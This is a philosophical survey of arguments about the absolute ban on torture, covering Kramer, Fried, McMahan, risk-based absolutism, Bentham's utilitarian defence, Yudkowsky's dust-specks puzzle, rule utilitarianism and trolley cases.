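Steinhoff thinks the language about gods conceals the lack of an argument. Police officers who point guns at a suspect and order him to lie on the ground direct his conduct by exploiting his fear of injury, and nobody thinks this sullies them. Officers who put a kidnapper in a painful armlock to find his victim do so because they lack the powers of gods. In another of Steinhoff's examples, a sadist swallows a woman alive, and she uses a pain device on the walls of his stomach to force him to vomit. She is using pain to make him act, but she is hardly playing god. Kramer could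 restrict his principle to captives, who, unlike the sadist, are at the mercy of the person inflicting the pain. The wrong would then lie in dominating a helpless person, and the distinction between making someone act and making him stop would matter much less.

Kramer thinks the ban on interrogational torture is only *weakly absolute*, not *strongly absolute*. Both kinds of duty always apply. A strongly absolute duty also outweighs any duty that conflicts with it, whereas a weakly absolute duty can be outweighed, and then the best course is to breach it and make amends. For example, someone who breaks a lunch appointment to help an injured pedestrian still owes her friend an apology.

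Steinhoff replies that, in an extreme emergency, officials would then seem to deserve punishment whether they tortured or refused. Kramer points out that a person can, without contradiction, have both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. He is right about the logic, but a ban that officials ought to break in an emergency isn't absolute in the sense the Frieds intend.

In a doctoral thesis, Wooldridge (2021) applies the idea of integrity to governments. He argues that torture violates the state's founding moral principles and so degrades the integrity of its institutions and officials. This argument avoids the complaint that a torturer who worries about his own integrity is being self-indulgent, but it gives a private person no reason to refrain from torture.

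### The five tortures left to happen

A constraint against torture forbids each of us to torture, even when doing so would reduce the total number of tortures. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Christian Tarsney says that a theory contains a constraint against a kind of act if it forbids us to perform one such act even to prevent several others. Suppose a gang is about to torture five prisoners, and you can find the prisoners only by torturing a gang member you have caught. An absolute ban forbids this, and it would also forbid you to torture one person today to stop yourself from torturing five tomorrow.

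An absolute ban can look paradoxical. If torture is so terrible, fewer people should suffer it, yet the ban forbids torturing one person even to save several others from torture. Charles Fried replies that the ban is a constraint on how we weigh good and evil, not an especially heavy consideration to be weighed with the rest. He compares it to the frame around a picture, which "is not part of the picture". This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't explain why anyone should accept such a constraint.

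Fried's explanation appeals to freedom. If everyone had a duty to minimise evil, there would always be some distant cruelty to prevent, and nobody would have time for a life of their own. We can avoid that only by giving more importance to what we do than to what we allow others to do. But while this explains why we are not *required* to devote our lives to reducing torture, it doesn't explain why we are *forbidden* to torture one person to save five, if we are willing to do it.

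A better reply is based on the status of the victims. Fried quotes John Rawls, who wrote that each person has an "inviolability founded on justice" that even everyone else's welfare can't override. Frances Kamm similarly argues that if it were permissible to torture one person to save five, nobody, including the five, would have the status of someone whom others may not torture for that purpose. The ban gives everyone this status, even if some people are tortured anyway. The five might well prefer less status and less pain, but the reply makes sense of a constraint that leaves more people to suffer. It is less successful at showing that the constraint must be absolute, because people would still have a very high status if torturing them were permitted only to save a million others.

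### The lost city

The most obvious objection to the ban is that a city might be destroyed because nobody would torture the man who knew where the bomb was. Fried responds by asking, "what shall we survive as?" He says that a surgeon who kills an old patient and transplants his organs into several young ones has become a murderer, and that the young patients survive as cannibals. Similarly, he argues, a nation that saves itself through inhumanity is no longer a democracy founded on decency.

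Fried admits that this is "not quite an argument". It is also unfair to the people who survive, because patients who knew nothing of the murder are not cannibals, and a child asleep in the city has not tortured anyone. Fried also considers the objection that America has survived dropping atomic bombs and torturing prisoners. He replies that anyone who demands that wrongdoing have bad consequences has already assumed that consequences are what matter. In his view, the only certain consequence of a wrong act is that it deserves to be condemned as wrong.

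That is a consistent answer to a consequentialist, but people who believe in moral constraints can also find the ban too strict. McMahan thinks most people would permit torturing one innocent person for a year if nothing else could save a billion innocent people from the same fate. Each of the billion has the same capacity for choice as that one person, so respect for that capacity doesn't obviously favour refusing.

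Fried's best reply is to ask what else we must allow once we allow one exception. Suppose the terrorist can withstand any pain but would talk if his captors tortured his small child. Anyone who thinks that saving enough lives can justify torture will have to approve of torturing the child if enough lives are at stake. McMahan accepts that this could be permissible if the stakes were high enough, as when a city with more than a million children would otherwise be destroyed. Many people will find that as hard to accept as the view that we must let the city be destroyed.

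### The line between torture and harsh treatment

McMahan argues that absolutists have an especially serious problem deciding where the threshold for torture lies. Nobody would believe that twisting someone's arm is wrong whatever the stakes, so absolutists must set the threshold fairly high. If suffering could be measured on a scale from 0 to 100 and torture began at 70, inflicting 69 might be permissible to save a city, but inflicting 70 would be wrong even to save the world. McMahan doubts that anyone can explain why such a small difference in suffering should matter so much.

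Absolutists can reply that treatment just short of torture is itself very hard to justify. If torture begins at 70 on a scale of pain, and it takes a threat to thousands of lives to justify inflicting 69, then 69 and 70 are both wrong in all ordinary cases. The sudden change from sometimes permissible to never permissible appears only in catastrophes. This reply is stronger than saying that all moral categories have vague edges. They do, but most of them don't separate what we may sometimes do from what we may never do.

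Another response, based on the arguments from Kant and natural law, is to define torture by the interrogator's aim rather than the amount of pain. On Tollefsen's view, an interrogator tortures when he sets out to damage the prisoner, and causing discomfort without that aim is different in kind. But people can damage or overwhelm someone slightly as well as severely, and it is implausible that intending to leave a prisoner mildly confused for ten minutes is wrong however much is at stake. The definition must therefore depend again on how severe the harm is.

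### Killing

McMahan finds it surprising that so many people who would ban torture absolutely are not absolutists about anything else. Most of them think killing is sometimes permissible. The two views are compatible, and the Lieber Code, which Abraham Lincoln's government issued to Union armies in 1863, combined them. It allowed soldiers to kill armed enemies but said that military necessity never permits torture to extort confessions. Its author, Francis Lieber, told his students that the whole world would condemn torturing an enemy even to obtain an important secret.

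Those who ban torture absolutely but permit some killing need to show that torture is wrong in a way that killing isn't, as Shue and Sussman try to do, or else extend the ban to other acts. Charles Fried also counts the judicial killing of the innocent, sexual violence and the abuse of children as absolute wrongs, and Tollefsen rules out all intentional killing. Tollefsen's position is more uniform, but it means that whether self-defence is permissible depends on what the defender intends.

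McMahan thinks that any absolute ban on torture conflicts with justice. If a man is about to kill a child and only killing him will stop it, the harm should fall on him because he is the wrongdoer. McMahan applies the same reasoning to a man who is about to torture a child and can be stopped only by torturing him, less severely than he would torture the child. An absolutist has to let him go ahead. Kramer can make an exception here if the pain merely incapacitates the man. Someone who thinks that all torture is wrong cannot, and I can find no reply that makes the result seem fair to the child.

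### Consent

An absolutist can set aside McMahan's paid volunteer by defining torture as non-consensual, as Miller does, but this move isn't equally available to every absolutist. A Kantian who objects to torture because it attacks a person's choices has good reason to respect the volunteer's choice, although Kant also believed in duties to oneself. Tollefsen holds that an act aimed at damaging someone's health is wrong even if she asks for it, which is why he opposes mercy killing.

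Suppose kidnappers promise to free a hundred hostages if a doctor tortures one volunteer, and a hostage's father agrees to be tortured. Under an absolute ban, the doctor may go ahead only if the father's consent means that the act is not torture. Otherwise the doctor must refuse, even though the one person with a complaint has waived it. McMahan notes that a right could be absolute in the sense that its owner can't waive or forfeit it, even if a great enough evil could override it. An absolutist about torture could hold that nobody can waive the right not to be tortured, but then the ban no longer protects people's control over their own lives.

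### The problem of risk

Absolutists must also decide what to do when they aren't sure whether an act falls under the ban. McMahan raises this problem for a ban on intentionally killing the innocent. Suppose that killing a man would save many lives, but there is a 60 per cent chance that he is innocent. A theory that permits killing him hardly forbids killing the innocent absolutely. The same seems true if the chance is only 5 per cent. So the ban must forbid killing him unless we are certain he is guilty, and since nobody is ever certain, it becomes a ban on intentionally killing anyone.

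Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes three ways in which an absolutist might respond:

- Forbid any act with the slightest chance of breaking the rule. Almost every act has some such chance, so this could forbid nearly everything.
- Forbid only acts that are certain to break it. Almost nothing is certain, so the rule would hardly ever apply.
- Set a threshold, such as 10 per cent, and forbid acts that carry a greater risk whatever their benefits.

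Frank Jackson and Michael Smith found a problem with the threshold, which seems the most sensible approach, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In Tarsney's restatement of their example, two skiers are heading down separate slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You believe that you may kill someone who is doing this deliberately but must never kill someone who is doing it innocently. Each skier has an independent 9 per cent chance of being innocent, and your threshold is 10 per cent, so you may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − (0.91 × 0.91), or about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold, so you may not shoot both.

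Tarsney answers that shooting both skiers is two choices, and that we should judge each separately. This holds even if you could hit both with one bullet, as long as you could also shoot them one at a time. But if the only way to shoot both is with a single bullet, there is just one choice, and it is forbidden. So whether you may kill the two men depends on whether you could kill them separately, which Tarsney concedes is very counterintuitive.

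A threshold can also look arbitrary. Tarsney tries to derive one from the principle of stochastic dominance, under which we should reject an option if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of success and a better chance of reaching some level. Suppose you have tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. You think breaking a promise is worse than any loss of enjoyment and keeping one is better than any gain. If you made no promise, going to the game would be better than painting. The table gives each option's chance of turning out at least as well as each possible result, depending on how likely it is that you promised.

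| At least as good as | Painting (50% chance you promised) | Game (50%) | Painting (49% chance you promised) | Game (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Painting, with no promise | 100% | 50% | 100% | 51% |
| The game, with no promise | 50% | 50% | 49% | 51% |
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% | 49% | 0% |

At 50 per cent, painting does at least as well as the game in every row and better in at least one, so you must paint. At 49 per cent, the game does better in one row, and the principle no longer rules it out. The principle therefore gives a reason for setting the threshold at one half. But it would be monstrous to run a 49 per cent risk of torturing someone, and Tarsney accepts that serious constraints seem to need a stricter limit, which the principle doesn't supply in simple cases like this one.

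Huemer considers applying the threshold to each potential victim instead of to the act as a whole, but this has plainly absurd results. If the limit is 10 per cent, it would be wrong to do something with a 10.1 per cent chance of torturing one person. Yet it could be permissible to divide ten million people into ten groups, choose one at random and torture everyone in it, because each person's risk would be exactly 10 per cent.

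Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, defends some forms of absolutism. He proves that a theory that judges each act by its own risks alone can't give an answer in every case, permit some risks, forbid others and still treat morally equivalent acts alike. Small risks add up, so a 1 per cent chance each week that a child will be tortured comes to about 41 per cent over a year. But a theory can avoid the contradiction by comparing the available acts, for instance by forbidding any act that is more wrongful than it needs to be. This demanding rule would require an official to choose the prison regime least likely to involve torture, however useful a harsher one might be.

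These problems affect a ban on all torture less than a ban on killing the innocent. A ban on all torture protects the guilty too, so uncertainty about a captive's guilt is irrelevant, and an interrogator can reduce his risk of torturing anyone almost to nothing by never hurting a prisoner on purpose. Uncertainty about guilt does matter to people who would permit torturing only the guilty. Mayerfeld argues that they need to be as certain of a captive's guilt as he is that Helsinki lies north of Athens, because courts that require proof beyond reasonable doubt still convict innocent people. This demand for full certainty is Huemer's zero-risk option, which isn't absurd here because it forbids torture without restricting the rest of life.

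It is not always clear which treatment counts as torture. If a harsh regime has a 9 per cent chance of amounting to torture for each prisoner, and the risks are independent, the chance that it amounts to torture for at least one of ten prisoners is about 61 per cent. An absolutist can avoid this problem by also rejecting borderline treatment, although that means giving up some methods that may be permissible.

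### Practical absolutism

Michael Davis's practical absolutism holds that no real situation will ever make torture right, which is a weaker claim than any of these bans. Mayerfeld counts it as one kind of absolutism, alongside the views that torture is wrong in every possible world and that it is always wrong in this one. Mayerfeld's own argument relies heavily on factual claims. He writes that there has never been a verified ticking bomb case, and that real captors never have the certainty that captors have in the story.

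A practical absolutist doesn't have to defend letting a city be destroyed. But his view, unlike a Kantian's, depends on evidence, and one good counterexample would refute it. Miller, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks there are realistic ones. In one, supplied by a former Australian police officer, a thief abandons a stolen car on a very hot day with a small child inside. The police catch him with property from the car, but he denies everything, and they beat him until he tells them where the car is. Miller thinks there is a strong moral case for the beating. The case involves no bomb or threatened city, and the police have good evidence against the thief.

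Davis could deny that the beating was severe enough to be torture, though the thief's agony makes that hard to argue. Mayerfeld replies more generally to stories of successful torture that once we know a captive had the information, we tend to imagine that his captors always knew he had it, and we forget the other captives they were just as sure about. This is a good reason to distrust such stories, but it is weaker in this case because the police found the stolen property before they hit anyone.

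McMahan adds that real cases can raise the same problem without exactly matching the ticking bomb case. Captors may reasonably believe that a man is guilty of terrorism and that he might know something that would save lives. Their lack of certainty doesn't by itself determine what they should do. To reach Davis's conclusion, a practical absolutist has to show that torture would be wrong at the levels of confidence captors can actually have. That requires a view about how much risk of torturing someone for nothing is acceptable.

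## The consequentialist case for torture, and the rule-based case against it

An absolute rule against torture forbids torturing one gang member even to stop the gang from torturing five prisoners. Consequentialists reject such a rule because they judge acts only by their results, and five tortures are worse than one. Jeremy Bentham described a similar choice in 1804, with a hundred victims instead of five. He thought a man who left them to suffer couldn't claim even the praise of "blind and vulgar humanity".

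### Bentham's manuscripts

Bentham wrote four short pieces on torture, two in the late 1770s and two in 1804, and published none of them. W. L. and P. E. Twining published the two early pieces in 1973. They included a footnote with three sentences from 1804, which defenders of legal torture later took up. Barela points out in *The Méndez Principles* that only 68 of the some 95,000 pages Bentham wrote were about torture. Philip Schofield, the general editor of Bentham's works, presumes that he eventually stopped advocating torture.

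Bentham defined torture as causing someone violent bodily pain to make him do or stop doing something, where the pain ends as soon as he complies. By this definition, a mother who pinches her child to make him put something down is torturing him. Bentham thought the prompt ending counted in torture's favour, because a judge who wants to punish a thief enough has to risk punishing him too much, whereas a torturer can stop as soon as he gets what he wants. Torture might even cause less suffering than locking a man up until he gives in.

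This defence works only if the victim can comply. Bentham saw the difficulty, and wrote of an innocent prisoner that "One may go on torturing and torturing him without end".

Bentham's favourite example in the 1770s was a pair of arsonists. The authorities catch one man setting fire to a house while his accomplice escapes, and they torture the prisoner until he names the other man. This is a weak case even by Bentham's own standards. He doesn't say that anyone's life is in danger or that the accomplice will set another fire, and the prisoner could give a false name, as Cesare Beccaria had already objected. Bentham wrote that torture could be "more terrible than twenty deaths" to its victim, so catching one arsonist hardly seems enough to outweigh it.

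Bentham did want safeguards. The authorities should have good grounds for thinking that the prisoner knows the answer and that they have no other practical way to get it, and in urgent cases they should choose methods that leave little pain afterwards. He also feared that torture would help a tyrant enforce hated laws. He would therefore allow it for crimes against individuals, such as robbery and arson, but not for most crimes against the government, because people accused of sedition "may in fact be the best friends and defenders of the people". A tyrant could still get round this rule by charging his critics with crimes against individuals.

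By 1804 Bentham had a much better example. In it, the authorities suspect, on evidence strong enough to arrest someone for a serious crime, that criminals are now inflicting agony on a large number of people. They hold one criminal who knows where it is happening and refuses to say. Bentham asks whether anyone should hesitate to torture him, at least as severely as the victims are suffering, to rescue "these hundred innocents". He was thinking of Ireland after the rebellion of 1798, where, he wrote, soldiers already used such severe methods outside the law and few people complained. The man he would now torture therefore resembled the rebels he had once wanted to protect.

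The example has an advantage over the ticking bomb case. The same kind of harm is at stake on both sides, so nobody has to decide whether torture is worse than death.

Barela thinks a utilitarian would oppose torture unless the captive has the information and ill-treatment is the most likely way to get it. He adds that captors can never fully satisfy the first condition, because they always act on suspicion. But utilitarians usually multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, so a strong suspicion that a hundred people are being tortured may be enough to justify torturing the captive.

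### The modern argument

Act utilitarians apply the test of best results to each act separately. Their argument for torture in the ticking bomb case goes like this:

1. The right act is whichever available act has the best overall results.
2. Everyone's life and suffering count equally when we compare results.
3. If the captors torture the terrorist, he will suffer terribly, and other people may suffer too, including the torturer.
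4. If the captors do anything else, the bomb will kill thousands of people.
5. Thousands of deaths are worse than all the harm the torture would do.
6. So the captors act rightly only if they torture him.

Someone who believes in moral constraints can reject the first premise and accept the rest of the argument. A critic who accepts the first premise has to dispute the facts, usually by arguing that torture produces false information or causes harms that its defenders overlook.

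Mirko Bagaric and Julie Clarke, two Australian legal academics, drew worldwide attention to a version of this argument with *Not Enough Official Torture in the World?* (2005). They argued that interrogators may inflict any form of harm on a suspect when many lives are in imminent danger. Times Higher Education's *Make torture legal, say law academics* (2005) reported that they would accept even the deaths of innocent people. Bagaric later wrote in the NZ Herald that "life-saving compassionate torture" is justified in the same way as other practices that sacrifice one person's interests for the greater good. He dismissed the objection that the victim doesn't consent, arguing that criminals don't consent to prison and enemy soldiers don't consent to being shot.

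Bagaric and Clarke also offer a formula for the strength of the case for torture. Written as a fraction, it is:

(W + L × P) / (T × O)

W is a weighting for whether the captive is a wrongdoer, L is the number of lives at risk, and P is the probability that he has the information. T is the time left, and O is the likelihood that other inquiries will prevent the disaster. On this view, torture is permissible when the result passes some threshold.

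The formula doesn't measure what a utilitarian cares about. It has no term for the chance that torture will make the captive talk. It also divides by O, the chance of success by other means, so the result grows without limit as O approaches zero, even if only one life is at risk and the captive probably knows nothing. And W has no obvious place in the formula, because a utilitarian counts a guilty person's pain as much as an innocent person's. Guilt can be evidence that someone knows about a plot, but P already covers that.

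### The terrorist's child, the sadists and the duty to torture

The legal scholar John Ip, in a reply to Bagaric also published in the NZ Herald, raises the case of a terrorist who will talk only if his captors torture his child. By Bagaric's reasoning, they should torture the child as long as the lives saved outweigh the child's pain and the father's anguish.

In *Torture, Slippery Slopes, Intellectual Apologists, and Ticking Bombs* (2005), O'Rourke, Chaudhri and Nyland quote Bagaric and Clarke as accepting the torture, in some circumstances, of innocent people who are "simply aware of the threatened harm". O'Rourke and her co-authors think this concession supports the fear of a slippery slope. But it follows directly from the consequentialist argument, which doesn't require the person tortured to be guilty. A witness who knows where the bomb is can at least end his pain by speaking, while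 the child can't.

Some people who aren't absolutists also object to torturing the child, and people who would allow it do so for different reasons. McMahan believes in constraints and thinks the child has a very strong claim against being tortured, but he would allow it when the stakes are enormous. An act utilitarian would allow it for any net gain. Suppose the terrorist would talk after an hour of his own agony or after a minute of his daughter's. On this view, if nothing else differs, the captors ought to torture the daughter because that causes less suffering in total.

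A utilitarian will reply that other things would differ. People would be terrified of a government that tortured children, and the captors could get the same result by playing the father a recording of screams. These are good reasons to expect that torturing a child would nearly always be wrong. But they only raise the number of lives that must be at stake to justify it, and they give no weight to the child's innocence, which most people think matters in itself.

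Suppose a regime tortures one prisoner on television, and a billion sadists enjoy watching. Bentham wrote of the pleasure of cruelty that "even this wretched pleasure, taken by itself, is good". If that is right, enough viewers could make the broadcast the best available act. *A Utilitarian Account of Article 3 ECHR*, an article that defends the ban on torture in the European Convention on Human Rights, answers that a sadist's pleasure could never outweigh the harm of torture in the real world. That is surely true of one sadist, but with a billion, a utilitarian would do better to point out that actors could fake the torture. The economist John Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, left sadistic preferences out of the calculation. This gives the right answer, but it excludes some satisfactions because of what people take satisfaction in, which is a moral judgement that adding up satisfactions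 can't supply.

Act utilitarians also have to say that torture is sometimes a duty. In their view an act is permissible only if no alternative has better results. When torture would have the best results, an interrogator who can't bring himself to do it acts wrongly, and so does a mother who hides her daughter from the interrogators. The stakes don't have to be high. In McMahan's bargain, someone tortures one innocent person for 100 minutes to spare another person 101 minutes of torture, and this too is a duty if everything else is equal. A utilitarian can soften this conclusion by separating wrongdoing from blame. Admiring people who shrink from torture may do a great deal of good, even on the rare occasions when they ought to torture. The interrogator would then deserve no blame for refusing, although he would still have acted wrongly.

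### Torture and dust specks

In a 2007 essay, "Torture vs. Dust Specks", the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether it would be worse for one person to be horribly tortured for fifty years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a speck of dust in the eye, which bothers them for a moment and does no other harm. The carets stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. Yudkowsky thinks the specks are worse.

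A simple argument for this is that each speck is slightly bad and the badness adds up. Someone who doubts that pains can be added like that still has to deal with a step-by-step argument, which only compares harms that are close together:

1. A finite series of harms leads from fifty years of torture down to a dust speck, and each harm in it is only slightly less bad than the one before.
2. Whenever some people suffer one of these harms, it would be worse for a million times as many people to suffer the next one down.
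3. If one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, then the first is worse than the third.
4. So some finite number of dust specks is worse than fifty years of torture for one person.

For example, a million people suffering torture for forty-nine years seems worse than one person suffering it for fifty. If the series has a million steps, the number of people who get a speck at the end has about six million digits. A tower of four threes already has about 3.6 trillion digits, so 3^^^3 people are far more than enough.

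The conclusion is about which outcome is worse. It justifies torturing a person to prevent the specks only if the right act is always the one with the best results. Someone who believes in moral constraints can accept the whole argument and still refuse to torture.

Many people will want to stop the argument earlier, but each way of doing so has a problem. One way is to say that the series has a break, where no number of people suffering the lesser harm can outweigh one person suffering the greater. If the break came between an hour of agony and fifty-nine minutes, it would be better for everyone on earth to suffer for fifty-nine minutes than for one person to suffer for an hour, which is very hard to believe. A defender might put the break where suffering starts to destroy a person's mind. But a little more suffering only makes a breakdown a little more likely, so the break would have to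 come at some tiny increase in risk, such as from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent. McMahan raised the same difficulty about where torture begins.

Another way to avoid this conclusion is to say that extra victims add less and less to the badness of an outcome, so that the total badness of dust specks always stays below that of torture. But the last person to get a speck minds it as much as the first did. If we treated serious pains in the same way, rescuing someone from agony would matter less when many strangers were already in agony elsewhere.

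A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, deny that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A must be worse than C. They can therefore accept every step and still say that the torture is worse than the specks. But the outcomes then no longer form a ranking, so someone who pays a small sum for each improvement could end up where she began, with less money.

The objection that nobody can put numbers on pain is less promising, because the argument relies only on the judgement that a vast number of people in agony is worse than a few in slightly greater agony. Anyone who refuses to make that judgement will have trouble explaining why torturing a million people is worse than torturing one.

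Intuitions are unreliable on both sides. People who are sure that no number of specks could outweigh torture can't really imagine 3^^^3 people, but nobody can imagine the crowds in the later steps of the argument either. Supporters of the argument can say that the size of the crowd doesn't matter, because each step replaces every sufferer with a million people who suffer almost as much. That makes the steps hard to reject, though a person may reasonably be more confident that the conclusion is false than that all of a million steps are true.

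Alastair Norcross, a utilitarian, accepts this kind of result. In "Comparing Harms" (1997) he argues that it could be permissible to let one person die to spare enough other people a mild headache. He points out that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet most of us think it permissible to keep a higher one because it is convenient for a great many drivers. The comparison is weaker for torture. Drivers share both the convenience and the risk, and nobody knows in advance who will die, whereas a torturer has a particular victim in front of him who gains nothing. Norcross could answer that if the victim were chosen at random from 3^^^3 people, each of them would run a far smaller risk than by crossing a road. It would be sensible to take that risk to avoid a speck. But the person who loses such a lottery, and never agreed to enter it, may still have a complaint.

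Other philosophers would add up harms only when they are close enough in seriousness. In "How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?" (2014), Alex Voorhoeve argues that a smaller claim counts only if it is serious enough compared with the strongest claim against it, so a dust speck counts for nothing against torture. On this view, the sadists' enjoyment doesn't count either, if each viewer's enjoyment is trivial compared with the prisoner's agony.

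The drawback is that your choice between two groups can depend on a third person whom you aren't going to help. Suppose you can save one person from fifty years of torture, a thousand people from losing a leg, or a vast number from a sprained wrist. Suppose also that a lost leg is serious enough to be weighed against torture, and a sprained wrist against a lost leg, but a sprained wrist isn't serious enough to be weighed against torture. If you can prevent only the lost legs or the sprained wrists, you should prevent the sprains, provided there are enough of them. But if you could also save the torture victim, the sprains no longer count, and you should save the thousand people from losing a leg.

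Limiting aggregation keeps trivial benefits from justifying torture. But even if we accept this consequence, the limit doesn't protect the terrorist or his child in the ticking bomb case, because the deaths at stake are serious enough to be weighed against the harm of torture. So are the hundred tortures in Bentham's example.

### Judging rules instead of acts

Rule utilitarians hold that an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. They can therefore admit that torture would do the most good in a particular case and still condemn it.

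Buha sets out their argument for a ban without exceptions. Before torturing someone, officials have to judge correctly that a threat is real, imminent and serious enough. They also have to be right that the captive has the information they need, that torture will make him disclose it, that what he discloses will be reliable, and that they can tell truth from lies. If they are wrong about any of these seven things, they have tortured someone for nothing. One captive seldom knows a whole plot, so they may have to make the same judgements about many captives to get a few fragments from each. The benefits of permitting torture are therefore small and doubtful, and the harms are large, especially if torture spreads once a government allows it.

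This is a strong argument against giving officials discretion, but a weaker one against every narrow exception. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, whose analysis Buha draws on, make the same comparison between a strict rule and a flexible standard and conclude that the standard does better. The argument is also about rules for officials, and the best rule for a police force might not be the best one for a father who has caught his daughter's kidnapper.

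*A Utilitarian Account of Article 3 ECHR* deals more directly with individuals. It still judges an act by whether it has the best results, but argues that people should usually make decisions by following firm principles, choosing those that would do the most good if widely accepted. They should calculate results only in exceptional circumstances, because people who calculated constantly would do it badly and could never form the lasting commitments that a good life requires. Philosophers call this indirect utilitarianism.

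The article considers three principles about torture. The first forbids it absolutely, the second allows a few narrow exceptions, and the third lets people weigh the right not to be tortured against other interests whenever they see fit. The article rejects the third because people facing an emergency will focus too much on the immediate danger and abuse that freedom. Choosing between the other two is much harder, because an absolute ban might one day let a terrorist start a nuclear war, while exceptions might eventually lead to tyranny. Following the philosopher James Griffin, the article argues that nobody can estimate such distant effects well enough to say which principle is better. A utilitarian may therefore simply decide to adopt the absolute ban.

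But another utilitarian may just as reasonably adopt the exceptions. The article concedes that this right is not strictly absolute, but one that some people choose to treat as absolute. Its argument therefore cannot show that an interrogator who has adopted the narrow exceptions and tortures the bomber has made a mistake. It is also unclear why our ignorance of the distant future should be decisive here and not elsewhere. If nobody can tell whether a few exceptions would do more harm than good, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that open-ended ones would.

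### Why not ban killing too?

Buha argues that the risk of error can justify banning torture completely without also justifying a ban on killing, because torture is harder to regulate. Soldiers shoot the wrong people and courts condemn the innocent, but a torturer depends on answers that he may be unable to check, and terms such as "imminent" and "catastrophe" have no clear limits. In a frustrating war, officials can stretch the word "suspect" to cover almost anyone. The ban on torture also symbolizes the law's refusal to use brutality, so lifting it could weaken other legal protections.

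These differences are real, but they don't separate torture from every kind of legal killing. A policeman deciding whether to shoot a fleeing suspect also has to guess, within seconds, how dangerous the man is. Capital punishment, which Buha also considers, allows much more time for checking but makes mistakes irreversible. A rule utilitarian might do better to compare the harm from banning all killing with the harm from banning torture. If nobody were allowed to kill in defence of themselves or others, violent people could do as they liked with everyone else. A society that never tortures loses much less, because it can still arrest people, question them and fight back. This is a good reason to permit killing in self-defence, but not executions, which a state can give up as easily as torture.

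*A Utilitarian Account of Article 3 ECHR* also argues that the two acts affect the people who commit them differently. A torturer, unlike a soldier, has to learn how to use his victim's suffering and choices against him, and the article argues that hardly anyone can do this and then behave decently everywhere else. This may well be true of someone who tortures for a living, but it is less plausible of a father who beats a kidnapper once and feels sick about it for years. The damage to one man's character is also small compared with the loss of a city, so the point counts mainly against training torturers and only slightly against a single act.

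### Keeping the rule in a disaster

Suppose a rule utilitarian faces the ticking bomb case, with every stipulation satisfied. He supports the ban because it prevents suffering, but he knows that keeping it today will cause far more suffering than breaking it. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called keeping a rule in such circumstances "rule worship." If the rule utilitarian instead adds an exception for every case in which breaking the rule would do more good, he will permit whatever an act utilitarian permits.

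One reply is that he can't know he is in such a case. People who think they have found a justified exception are often wrong, so a person who trusts his rule more than his judgement may do better in the long run. This is a good answer in real life, but it changes the example, which stipulates that he knows. It also makes the ban depend on human error, so with a perfect lie detector and better evidence, the best rule might permit some torture.

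Indirect utilitarians have a subtler reply. They argue that nobody can be horrified by torture and also switch the horror off whenever torture would do more good. If people with that horror do more good overall than people without it, we should want to be like them and raise our children that way. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit called it "blameless wrongdoing" when the best character leads someone to a worse act. The interrogator who can't torture the bomber is the sort of person he ought to be, but an indirect utilitarian still has to say that he acted wrongly and would have done the right thing if he had overcome his horror. An absolutist believes that he was right to refuse, because torture is always wrong.

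Brad Hooker, a leading rule consequentialist, avoids the charge of rule worship in another way. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), he argues that the best set of rules would include a requirement to prevent disasters, which can outweigh the other rules when enough is at stake. People who had learned these rules would ordinarily keep their promises and refrain from harming others, but would make exceptions to prevent a disaster such as the destruction of a city. Allowing such exceptions is much more sensible than keeping every rule at any cost. It also removes the main reason to think that rule consequentialism must support an exceptionless moral ban on torture, because the requirement is meant to cover disasters like the ticking bomb.

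## Trolley cases and the difference between harming as a means and as a side effect

Many people who reject consequentialism still think it is sometimes permissible to kill one person to save five. If they are right, it may seem to follow that torturing one person to save five is sometimes permissible too, because torture often harms its victim less than death would. Whether this follows depends on why the killing is permissible. Philosophers have studied that question mainly through imaginary cases about runaway trams and trolleys.

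### The switch and the footbridge

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he takes will die. Foot thought he should clearly steer towards the one. She compared him with a judge facing rioters who will kill five hostages unless he finds them a culprit for a crime. The judge doesn't know who did it and can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most of us are appalled by the idea of framing the man, even though one person would die instead of five, as in the tram case.

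Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) gave the examples their best-known forms. In the switch case, the driver has fainted, and a passer-by can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead of five. In the footbridge case, you are standing above the track beside a very heavy man, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path. According to the New Statesman (2025), most people think it is right to turn the trolley but wrong to push the man.

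One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. It holds that we may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the traditional conditions. The act must not be wrong in itself, the agent must not intend the bad effect, the good effect must not come about through the bad one, and the good must be important enough to make up for the harm. The passer-by at the switch meets these conditions, because the workman's death does nothing to save the five. Foot notes that if the man on the side track survived by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver wouldn't get off and kill him. The judge, however, needs his victim to die, so if the hanging failed he would have to kill him some other way.

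Foot rejected this explanation. Suppose a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom nobody can move. His death would be a side effect, yet making the gas seems wrong. Foot concluded that the cases differ because the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The tram driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge and the hospital would injure one person to help others.

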